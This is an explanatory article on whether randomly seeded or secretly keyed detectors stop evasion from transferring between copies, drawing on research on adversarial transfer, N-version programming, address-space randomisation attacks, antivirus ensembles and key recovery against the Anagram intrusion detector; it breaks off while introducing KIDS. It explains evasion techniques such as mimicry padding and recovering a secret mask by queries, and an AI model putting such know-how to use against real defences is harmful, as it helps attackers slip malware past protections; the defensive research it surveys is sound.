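# Randomly seeded and secretly keyed detectors as a defence against evasion that transfers

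## Detectors, keys and the transfer of evasion

A detector is a program that labels an input as acceptable or unwanted. Mail services run detectors on attachments, companies run them on network traffic, and websites run them on pictures that may be forgeries. Developers build many detectors with machine learning. They supply labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels mostly match the ones supplied. Training a detector takes much more work than copying one, so the same trained detector often runs on many machines. An attacker who gets an input past one copy can then get the same input past all of them.

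Randomly seeded and secretly keyed detectors are meant to prevent evasion from transferring. The defender trains or configures each copy (each *instance*) with a different random seed or secret key, hoping that an input made to get past one instance will fail against the others. Some designs also combine several instances into an ensemble that gives a single decision. The amount of protection depends on how alike the instances remain after training and on what the attacker can see.

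### Scores, thresholds and evasion

A typical detector assigns each input x a score s(x) and flags the input if the score is at or above a threshold τ. A false alarm is a harmless input that is flagged, and a miss is an unwanted input that is not. Lowering τ reduces misses but adds false alarms, which often limit how low the defender can set it. For example, a mail service that handles ten million harmless attachments a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, flags 10,000 of them.

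A toy malware detector scores programs on three signals. It adds 3 points if a program's code is compressed so that its contents are hard to read, adds 2 if the program sets itself to start with the computer, and subtracts half a point for every line of text typical of office software. The threshold for flagging a program is 4. A malicious program with the first two traits and no office text scores 5, so the detector flags it. If its author pastes three lines of office text into a part of the file that the program never uses, the score drops to 3.5 and the detector passes the file, but the program still does exactly what it did before.

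Evasion means changing an unwanted input so that a detector passes it while it still does what the attacker wants. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. The permissible changes depend on the domain. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change, so that a person still sees the same picture. For malware, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that the program only has to keep its malicious behaviour. No human looks at the bytes, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) notes that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still a valid malware sample if it still does its damage. Malware authors can therefore change more of the input than image attackers can, but a careless change can stop the program from running.

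### Why evasion transfers

Suppose the defender trains two more instances of the toy detector, B and C, from different seeds, with A as the original. B has weights of 2.8, 2.3 and −0.4 for the three signals, and C has 3.1, 2.2 and −0.3; both keep the threshold at 4. All three detectors flag the original program. The file with three added lines scores 3.9 on B, which passes it, and 4.4 on C, which flags it. With five added lines, the file scores 2.5 on A, 3.1 on B and 3.8 on C, so all three pass it. The attacker evaded B and C without knowing anything about them, by adding more text than was needed to evade A.

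A detector's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its score equals the threshold, and evasion transfers from A to B when the changed input crosses both boundaries. Let d_A and d_B be the distances from an input to A's and B's boundaries in a chosen direction. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the gap |d_A − d_B| is usually smaller than d_A, even when A and B are quite different kinds of model. An attacker who overshoots A's boundary by that gap also reaches B's. The researchers also note that the changes that work against a model fill a space of many dimensions, and that the more dimensions two such spaces have, the more likely they are to overlap.

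*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that only the detectors' boundaries matter for any single input. The changed input evades B if it lies on the harmless side of B's boundary, and architecture, training data and seed affect the result only by moving that boundary.

Why should separately trained detectors put their boundaries in nearly the same place? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to the data. Write the label y as +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any number that one can compute from the input. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

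E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if a correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Office text in the toy detector is useful, because harmless programs contain more of it, but not robust, because anyone can paste it in. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness. Any instance trained on the same files is therefore likely to learn the office-text feature whatever its seed, and an attack on that feature works on every instance that learned it. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example arises this way, and they cite constructed examples that exploit no such feature. The account also extends beyond images. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) reports that transfer between two such detectors rises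 with the share of brittle features they have in common.

Similar boundaries, overlapping spaces and shared features are largely compatible explanations of why evasion transfers between detectors. For example, detectors that rely on the same features tend to have similar boundaries. Writers sometimes list the three as rival explanations, as *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) does.

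In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) associate higher transfer with detectors sharing a network design, a broader family of designs, pretraining (the general training a network gets before its specific task) and training data. A defender who changes only the seed changes none of these. Adversarial training, which adds evasive examples with their correct labels to the training set, may even make the problem worse. It can leave models with different architectures sensitive in the same places, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026).

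Adversarial examples often transfer between models, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task on which they fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although neither model is robust. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer depends directly on how similar the models are. It recommends drawing varied models from the "Rashomon set", the collection of models that fit the data about equally well. Varying the instances of a detector could therefore limit transfer, but the main difficulty is doing so without missing more malware. If only a few signals separate malware from ordinary programs, an instance that drops them catches less malware, and instances that keep them share a weakness.

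### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate from instance A to instance B is the share of inputs made to evade A that also evade B:

T(A→B) = (number of inputs that evade both A and B) ÷ (number of inputs made to evade A that do evade it).

If 200 altered files evade A and 140 of those also evade B, the transfer rate T(A→B) is 70%. Identical copies have a transfer rate of 100%. The figures below are invented and cover three instances, of which C is the strictest.

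| Inputs made to evade | Share that evades A | Share that evades B | Share that evades C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 100% | 45% |
| C | 85% | 80% | 100% |

The table is not symmetric because an input changed enough to pass a strict instance will often pass a lax one, while the reverse is less likely. Similarly, the five-line file passed all three toy detectors, but the three-line file passed only two. The pairwise rates also don't determine how many inputs evade every instance. Given these rates, the share of inputs made against A that evade both B and C could be from 10% to 40%, depending on how many of the same files B and C miss.

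Published transfer rates can be hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Mamede and colleagues divide by the number of forged images that the target detected before the attack, whether or not the altered version fooled the detector it was made for. An attack that often fails against that detector therefore has a lower transfer rate than it would under the definition above. Under either definition, it is good practice to exclude inputs that the target missed before the attack, because otherwise the rate includes the target's ordinary errors.

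A low transfer rate also shows only that finished inputs rarely evade a new detector. The attacker's method of making them can still work there. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, distinguishes replaying ready-made files against a new target from using a learned way of altering files to make new ones for that target.

### Seeds, keys and fresh randomness

Discussions of randomised defences often run together three things that behave differently under attack.

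A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training on the same data with two different seeds gives two instances with different parameters, both trained for the same task. The seed need not be secret, and hiding it protects little once an attacker has the resulting parameters.

A *key* is a secret value that determines how a detector transforms or reads its input, both in training and in operation, while the method stays public. It might determine which features the detector computes, or how it scrambles an image before classifying it. Suppose a key removes office text from the signals used by a fourth toy instance, D. Pasting office text into a file then doesn't lower D's score, and an attacker without the key cannot tell which signals D uses. But because the key is fixed, D always returns the same result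 for the same file, so an attacker who can collect results gradually learns how D behaves.

*Fresh randomness* means random choices drawn anew for each decision, so the same file may pass once and fail the next time. An attacker has no lasting secret to steal, but can resubmit a file in the hope that it passes. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a detector that adds one fixed secret vector to its outputs. Anyone who knows roughly what an output should have been can subtract that from the observed output to recover the vector. Recovering fresh noise this way would not help with later decisions, because each one uses new noise.

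### Kerckhoffs' principle

The rule that only the key should be secret comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form: security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Kerckhoffs' third requirement was that users can easily change their keys. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

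Applied to detectors, the principle allows the attacker to know the training procedure, the architecture and how the detector uses the key. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the defender can efficiently replace the secret after a leak and that an attacker cannot extract anything about it by querying the system.

Both conditions are harder to meet for a detector than for a cipher. Replacing a cipher key means choosing a new number. If a detector's key was used in training, replacing it means retraining the detector, rechecking its false-alarm rate and distributing the new version. Extraction is also harder to prevent, because a detector has to give answers and each answer depends on the key. The design therefore has an inherent risk of *key recovery*, which means working out the key from the detector's answers to chosen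 inputs.

A detector's key also differs from a cipher's in what a wrong guess produces. With a good cipher, a wrong key yields gibberish, but a wrong key for a detector yields another working detector for the same task, possibly with almost the same boundary. The attacker may therefore never need the right key, even if it has 256 bits and so 2^256 possible values. The protection depends on how much the boundary moves from one key to the next, which the key's length does not measure.

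There is also no proof to rely on. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that widely used algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that the case for most defences is that they have worked in tests. The tests therefore need a strong attacker. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of everything about the defence except its secrets, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation against anything weaker to be of very limited use. Against a keyed detector, an adaptive attacker knows that keys exist, generates some of their own and looks for inputs that evade detection with every one of those keys.

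### What the attacker can reach

Security researchers distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker can inspect the detector's parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot. A finer division is more useful for seeded and keyed detectors, because the protection a key provides depends on the attacker's access.

An attacker may be able to inspect one instance of a detector, for example by taking apart a purchased security product. The key does not protect that instance, because the attacker can read the key or study the parameters trained with it. To evade the other instances, the attacker depends on transfer. Defenders vary their copies to make this harder, and different keys can help in principle, to the extent that they lower the transfer rate. If every copy has the same key, an attacker who extracts it from one copy has the key to all of them.

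An attacker without an instance of the detector can train *substitute models*, which imitate it, and make evasive inputs against those. Because the key is secret, the substitutes will have the wrong keys, but again this hinders the attacker only if detectors with different keys really differ. An attacker can also easily train many substitutes. Someone with twenty can alter the same file in twenty ways and needs only one version to get through, so, as Mamede and colleagues warn, an average transfer rate can badly understate the risk.

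The key offers much less protection against an attacker who can query the deployed system. The answers come from the keyed detector that the attacker wants to evade, so the attacker can adjust a file step by step without learning the key. Some of these attacks use the detector's score and others need only its final label. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also use the answers as labels to train a substitute model, which then reproduces part of the key's effect. The key does deny the attacker a good starting point, and it may raise the number of queries needed. For further protection, the defender has to limit queries, hide scores or detect the probing. Nasr and colleagues say that query attacks and transfer attacks both remain possible against any defence built on a small set of secrets.

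Finally, the attacker may hold the key, through a leak, an insider, a captured copy or key recovery. The detector is then only as hard to evade as it would be if the key were public. It can be easier to evade than an ordinary detector if the key had removed useful signals. The defender can switch to a new key, which helps as long as the attacker does not obtain it too.

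## Software versions, memory layouts and virus scanners

Engineers have used both separately built copies and secret random settings in ordinary software, and researchers have measured how often the copies fail together and how long the settings stay secret.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming guards against programming mistakes by having several people write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another. All the versions run on each input, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. The benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether real programs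 fail independently. By then, Airbus had already put two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310 airliner.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered out mistakes the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

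The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. To find how many shared failures independence would produce, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the versions' failure rates. Then, for any one input:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

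Some pairs shared far more failures than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The transfer rate was 100% from version 8 to version 20 but about 35% in the other direction, because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs.

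The students at the two universities had made some of the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused these errors. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places, much as separately trained detectors learn the same brittle features.

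Voting still helped, since a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average and a majority of three failed on about 40. A majority of three independent versions with the same failure rates would have failed on about one. The inputs were random, and only about one in 800 made several versions fail together, but an attacker would search for such inputs.

### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

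The critics said that their own work had produced different results. A UCLA team had written six versions of a program in six programming languages, and only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical. Knight and Leveson answered that a voting system breaks down when versions fail on the same input, whether or not the underlying mistakes are identical. Many of the shared failures in their own programs came from mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined those faults in detail. Knight and Leveson also said they could find no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

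Avizienis and his colleagues also blamed a casual process, in which students worked from a short specification for a class project and did too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their failure rates were lower than those the UCLA group had published. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated algorithms and intermediate results, which left programmers less room to differ than their own six-page one. This seems a fair answer on quality, but it doesn't settle whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson themselves said that nobody had run the controlled comparison.

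Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Joseph, one of the former students, held that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, since versions that fail in different ways produce no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. This argument applies less to detectors, because they have only two possible answers, so two detectors that miss the same file have made the same error.

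The best support for the original result came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported the experiment, and its authors included both Knight and one of the critics, Kelly. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment also showed that the programs did not fail independently, although a majority vote of three programs again failed much less often than a single program, on about 0.02% of inputs compared with 0.6%.

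Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions did not fail independently on their particular problem, and that designers should not assume independence elsewhere without evidence. The cost of writing extra versions used to limit interest in N-version programming. Language models have made them much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

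### A secret arrangement of memory

Address-space randomisation relies on a secret memory layout instead of on different programmers. It defends against attacks that exploit a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program copies more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. The excess overwrites neighbouring data and can redirect the program to code the attacker chooses, but the attacker has to know the address of that code. If every computer arranges memory the same way, one address works on all of them. Shmatikov's *Address Space Layout Randomization* gives the example of the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 database servers with the same code.

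With randomisation, the operating system loads each program's code at a random position in memory when the program starts. The position works like a key because it has to stay secret, while the method can be public. On 32-bit computers, PaX, a security extension for Linux, randomised 16 bits of the shared libraries' position, which gave 65,536 possibilities.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked an Apache web server protected in this way. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they added one modelled on a real bug. Their attack had to find only one secret position, with 16 bits, whereas earlier attacks of the same type had to find two, or 40 bits if guessed together. A wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection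 hang for 16 seconds, so the attackers knew they had found the position. Over ten trials, they took 216 seconds on average to gain control of the server, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

Someone signing as "Brad" on the Dailydave mailing list objected that the attack's time depended on Apache handling 150 connections at once, which other server programs would not do. Shacham and colleagues acknowledge that this number limited the attack's speed, and say that it was Apache's default setting. Fewer connections would have slowed the attack without changing the number of guesses it needed.

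### Changing the secret after every guess

A defender might choose a new layout after each failed guess, but Shacham and colleagues show that this at most doubles the attacker's expected effort. Let N be the number of equally likely layouts, here 65,536.

If the layout stays fixed, the attacker tries the possibilities one by one and never repeats any. The right layout is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list, so the expected number of guesses is

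(1 + 2 + … + N) ÷ N = (N + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 32,768.

If the layout changes after every guess, a failure rules nothing out, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/N. Let E be the expected number of guesses. The attacker makes one guess and, with probability 1 − 1/N, is back where they started:

E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E, so E = N = 65,536.

Constantly changing the memory layout only stops the attacker from ruling out wrong guesses. Against a fixed layout, ruling them out halves the average number of guesses needed, so constant change adds as much protection as one more secret bit.

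| Guesses made | Chance of success, fixed layout | Chance of success, new layout each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |

Constantly changing the memory layout adds almost no protection against an attacker who can make only a hundred guesses, because a hundred failed guesses rule out very few of the 65,536 possible layouts.

The calculation also applies to a detector that changes its key after every failed attempt, if each attempt tests only one key and reveals nothing about the others. Neither condition is certain to hold. An attacker who learns about many keys from one answer, as in key recovery by queries, loses more when the key changes. But an altered file may evade the detector under many keys. If it evades detection under one key in five, an attacker who faces a new random key on each attempt needs five attempts on average, however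 many keys exist.

### Longer addresses, leaks and alarms

Adding secret bits helps much more than changing them often, because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A 32-bit computer had little room for more bits. Shacham and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 bits when a program starts, which would have lengthened the average attack from 216 seconds to about an hour. They expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available. At the speed of their experiment, an attacker would need about 115 years on average to guess 40 bits, and so many crashes would be hard to miss. But a 32-bit program on a 64-bit computer remained as exposed as before.

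An attacker who can read the secret doesn't need to guess it. PaX moved each area of memory as a block, so the distances between functions inside a library stayed the same, and one leaked address revealed all the others in that area. Shacham and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that used a different kind of bug to read such an address from a running program. Increasing the randomness from 16 bits to 40 doesn't protect against this kind of leak. Frequently changing the layout helps more against leaks than against guessing, because a leaked address soon goes out of date.

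Finer randomisation can make leaks more likely. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can add 10 to 12 bits of randomness by shuffling the functions within a library. But programs on the same computer share their libraries, so any user can look up the order, and so can an attacker who takes over any one of the computer's servers. The order also stays the same until someone recompiles the library, and recompiling is slow.

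The PaX developers recommended watching for crashes, since wrong guesses cause so many. Shacham and colleagues doubted that the watcher could respond usefully. If it shuts the server down, anyone can take a website offline by making a few bad guesses. If it alerts an administrator, the attack will probably finish before the administrator works out what is happening. If it reacts only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and, by the arithmetic above, succeed in about two and a half days on average. Blocking the source of the guesses fails against an attacker who controls hundreds of thousands of computers and uses each one once.

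### Ten antivirus engines

Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) applied the N-version idea to malware detection in *CloudAV*. Their service received new programs from computers on a university campus and passed them to ten antivirus engines (the detectors inside antivirus products) and two tools that ran each program and monitored its behaviour. Different companies built most of the engines, so the ensemble was more varied than one made by changing a seed.

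The researchers tested the ten engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year, with the engines' updates fixed at the end of that year. The table gives average detection over all combinations of engines, counting a sample as detected if at least one engine in the combination flags it.

| Age of the malware | 1 engine | 2 engines | 3 engines | 5 engines | 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
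| Under 1 week | 59.6% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Under 1 month | 63.1% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Under 3 months | 73.9% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

Extra engines helped most with new malware, and the second engine added far more than the tenth. The choice of engines also mattered. On malware less than a week old, the best three together detected 93.6% and the worst three detected 69.1%, which was less than the 79% detected by the best single engine.

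The individual detection rates also give the miss rates expected if the engines failed independently. On the newest samples, two independent engines would both have missed about 16% on average, compared with 22% for the real pairs. Ten independent engines would all have missed about 0.006%, but the real ten missed 5.6%, roughly a thousand times as much. Testing only pairs would have made the engines seem fairly close to independent and led to a large overestimate of how much ten would detect.

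A likely reason is that some malware was too new for any company to have dealt with. Oberheide and colleagues replayed a year of updates for one engine, McAfee's, and found that it took 48 days on average to start detecting a sample, counting only those it eventually detected. The samples were also ordinary malware found in circulation. Nobody had altered them to evade these ten engines, so the 94.4% does not measure how well the ensemble would detect malware altered for that purpose.

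### How far engines agree

VirusTotal, a public service that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines, had 76 engines from 72 companies, according to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025). The number of separate opinions is smaller because companies license engines to one another and buy one another's products. *MalDICT* (2023) found 11 products in its data that used the BitDefender engine to some degree. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines the engines' names for malware, therefore counts related products that give the same answer as a single vote.

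Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, rescanned about 14,000 files every day for more than a year. They found five closely correlated groups of engines that changed their verdicts at similar times, and warned against treating the members of a group as independent. They also concluded that companies widely copy one another's verdicts. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2021) disputes that copying is the main source of the correlation, based on 25 million VirusTotal reports from more than a decade. The cause matters because a defender can more easily avoid products that share an owner or engine than products whose makers quietly copy a competitor's verdicts.

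Different kinds of scanner agree much less. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal, a static-analysis tool and a scanner called SkillSpector on more than 67,000 "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.082 for any pair. A flag from only one scanner may be a threat that the others missed or a false alarm, so the low agreement doesn't show that the three together detect nearly everything.

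An ensemble raises fewer false alarms when more of its engines must agree before it flags a file, but it also detects less malware. Oberheide and colleagues gathered 12 harmless files that at least one of their engines had wrongly flagged, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools. When one flag was enough, the ensemble flagged all 12 and detected 97.7% of the year's malware. Requiring two flags reduced the false alarms to five and detection to 96.3%, and requiring four removed all the false alarms and reduced detection to 93.9%. Because the files were chosen for having been wrongly flagged, they cannot give a false-alarm rate, but they clearly show the direction of the trade-off. *MH-1M* (2025) also reports significantly lower detection of Android malware when more engines have to agree.

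A few engines can cause most of the false alarms. *DomainHarvester* (2024) used VirusTotal to check web domains. When one flag was enough to count a domain as malicious, over 80% of the false alarms were domains flagged only by three particular engines. A defender can drop such engines or require more flags, but requiring more flags also makes evasion easier. With ten engines and a one-flag rule, an attacker has to get a file past all ten. If the rule requires four flags, getting past any seven is enough.

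## Intrusion detectors with a secret key: Anagram and KIDS

Computers on a network exchange data in packets. A packet's payload is its content, such as a request for a web page. An intrusion detector reads payloads on their way to a server and raises an alarm when one looks like an attack. Detectors that search for byte sequences from known attacks miss new attacks. An anomaly detector instead learns what a site's ordinary traffic looks like and flags whatever differs too much from it.

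Anagram (2006) and KIDS (2010) are anomaly detectors whose designers added secret keys so that attackers could not work out what the detectors would accept as normal. Other researchers later recovered both keys by sending the detectors chosen payloads.

### Padding an attack with normal traffic

PAYL, which researchers at Columbia University published in 2004, recorded how often each byte value occurred in a site's traffic. Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee then built a worm that could evade it by monitoring the site's traffic, re-encoding its code in common bytes, and padding each packet until the byte frequencies looked normal. Security researchers call this a mimicry attack. The padding could be nonsense because PAYL mostly ignored the order of the bytes.

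Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006), in *Anagram*, presented a successor that looks at short sequences of bytes, known as n-grams. With n = 5, the text "GET /news" contains five of them, from "GET /" to "/news". There are 256⁵ possible 5-grams, about 1.1 trillion, and a packet contains only a thousand or so. Estimating how often each one occurs would therefore take far too much traffic. Anagram records only which n-grams occurred in training, and scores a packet by the share that did not:

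score = (n-grams not seen in training) ÷ (all n-grams in the packet).

Anagram keeps this record in a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each n-gram in the training traffic, Anagram uses several hash functions (formulas that turn an input into a seemingly random number) to compute positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To check an n-gram later, it computes the n-gram's positions the same way and looks at those bits. If any of them is still 0, the n-gram is certainly new. If all of them are 1, it has almost certainly occurred before, although other n-grams may have set the same bits. The models took up about 8 megabytes.

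Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of traffic to a Columbia web server, then tested it on the next 72 hours and on six real worms and other attacks. With 5-grams and a threshold low enough to detect every attack, it flagged 0.006% of the harmless packets. A version that counted n-gram frequencies flagged 0.089%. Adding a second filter, which held n-grams from known attacks and viruses, reduced false alarms further by giving extra weight to new n-grams that matched its contents.

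They also adapted the PAYL worm, using code from Lee's group. They padded its packets with long addresses of pages on the target site, because these consist of n-grams already in Anagram's model. In the version with the most padding, it filled 1,191 of the 1,460 bytes in each packet. The remaining bytes had to hold the attack and the code to decode it, so at least 15% to 20% of the n-grams were not in the model, and Anagram detected every version. But detecting the version with the most padding required a threshold that also flagged about 0.1% of harmless packets, or roughly ten an hour on that server.

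### A secret mask

An attacker can lower the score by putting less of the attack in each packet. In the extreme case Wang and colleagues considered, each packet contains a single instruction and is otherwise normal. To catch such packets, the threshold has to be close to zero, and the detector then flags 10% to 25% of all packets.

Wang and colleagues added a secret mask to Anagram to make padding harder to plan. The mask is a random pattern of zeros and ones, repeated along each packet, that splits the packet into two parts: the bytes at the zeros and the bytes at the ones. Anagram scores each part separately and uses the higher score. An attacker without the mask cannot tell which padding will be scored with which piece of the attack. The table gives an invented example.

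| | N-grams | New n-grams | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole packet | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Part A | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Part B | 600 | 30 | 5% |

At a threshold of 20%, Anagram passes this packet when it scores the whole packet at once, but flags it when it uses the mask, because most of the attack happens to fall in part A.

A mask that picked out single bytes would break up the n-grams, so each run of zeros or ones has to be at least ten long. Wang and colleagues also required that neither part be more than twice the size of the other. A hundred free bits would allow 2^100 patterns, but there are only about 4.5 million ways to divide 100 positions into runs of ten or more. That is equivalent to a 22-bit key, only six bits more than PaX used to hide the position of a program's libraries.

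Wang and colleagues tried two versions of the idea. For PAYL they built a separate model for each part of the packet, which stopped the mimicry attack but made the detector much slower. For Anagram they kept one model and applied the mask only when scoring. They tested this version with ten random masks for each n-gram length. On average the false-alarm rate was about the same as without a mask, although it varied more. The test measured how much the mask worsened performance on ordinary attacks, so it doesn't show how well the mask works against an attacker who knows it is there.

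### Recovering the mask

In *Randomized Anagram revisited*, Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014) acted as that attacker and recovered the mask. They needed to send payloads of their choice and learn whether Anagram classed each one as normal or anomalous, but they did not need the score. Pastrana Portillo's doctoral thesis, *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (2014), explains the method in detail and tests it on a copy of Anagram trained on about 102,000 web payloads.

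The attacker starts with a packet that scores just below the threshold. One more unfamiliar byte in the higher-scoring part makes Anagram flag the packet, while the same byte in the other part usually doesn't. By testing one position at a time, the attacker can learn which positions belong to the higher-scoring part and so recover the mask. The results are less reliable near the edges of a block or next to bytes that are already unfamiliar, so Pastrana Portillo repeated the process with several starting packets and took a majority vote.

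Fifteen starting packets were enough to recover a two-part mask of 128 positions perfectly. He also tested masks that divide the packet into more than two parts. With seven parts and 256 positions, 40 starting packets recovered 82% of the mask, which he considered enough for evasion.

The attacker needs many more queries than starting packets, because they have to test every position with each packet and repeat the tests for each part. That works out to about 15 × 128 × 2 ≈ 3,800 queries for the simple mask and 40 × 256 × 7 ≈ 72,000 for the complex one, plus a few to prepare each starting packet. If each site has its own mask, the attacker has to repeat the work at every site.

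Getting the answers may be harder than sending the queries, since an intrusion detector normally reports to the site's administrators, not to the sender. Pastrana Portillo describes two situations in which the attack might be practical, but does not claim that it is. In the first, a consultant hired to audit the system could briefly have full control of the detector. In the second, an attacker might have an accomplice or a compromised machine inside the organisation, or might infer the answers from the system's response time.

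To make a high false-alarm rate tolerable, Wang and colleagues suggest sending suspicious packets to a closely monitored copy of the server, which answers normally but more slowly. If the extra delay were large enough to measure over the network, an attacker could time the replies to find out which packets Anagram had flagged.

### Why a known mask is worse than none

Once the attacker knows the mask, the threshold makes Anagram easier to evade than it would be without a mask. *Randomized Anagram revisited* therefore calls this form of randomisation a double-edged sword.

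Let the two parts contain T₁ and T₂ n-grams, of which N₁ and N₂ are new, and let T and N be the totals for the packet. If we ignore the n-grams that cross from one block to the next, then

N/T = (T₁/T) × (N₁/T₁) + (T₂/T) × (N₂/T₂) ≤ max(N₁/T₁, N₂/T₂).

The score of the whole packet is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, so the higher of those scores is never below it. Taking the higher score therefore raises the scores of harmless packets as well as attacks. Joining separate blocks raises them further, because it creates byte sequences that never occurred in training. In Pastrana Portillo's tests, the scores of harmless packets rose more than those of attacks. A defender who uses a mask therefore has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down.

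Suppose the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. An attacker who doesn't know the mask may still do worse than before, since an unlucky split can push one part of the packet over 30%. But an attacker who knows the mask can spread the attack evenly, so that both parts have the same score as the whole packet. Up to 30% of the n-grams can then be new, compared with 20% without a mask. Pastrana Portillo demonstrated this by altering a cross-site scripting attack, which plants a malicious script in a web page, to pass the masked detector.

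One remedy is to score the whole packet as well, using the original 20% threshold, and flag the packet if it fails either test. Even with a stolen mask, attacks would then be no harder to detect than with no mask, but the defender would get false alarms from both tests. Another is to draw a new mask for every packet, which would disrupt the recovery method because it has to compare Anagram's answers under the same mask. The attacker could still resend a packet in the hope of a favourable split.

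### Splitting payloads into secret words

KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System) has a key that determines how it reads a payload. It grew out of *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection* (Mrdovic and Perunicic, 2008), which presented a detector that split web requests into words. The detector ended a word at any of 20 delimiter characters, such as spaces, slashes and question marks. It learned the words in normal traffic and scored each new packet by the percentage of its words that it had not seen before.

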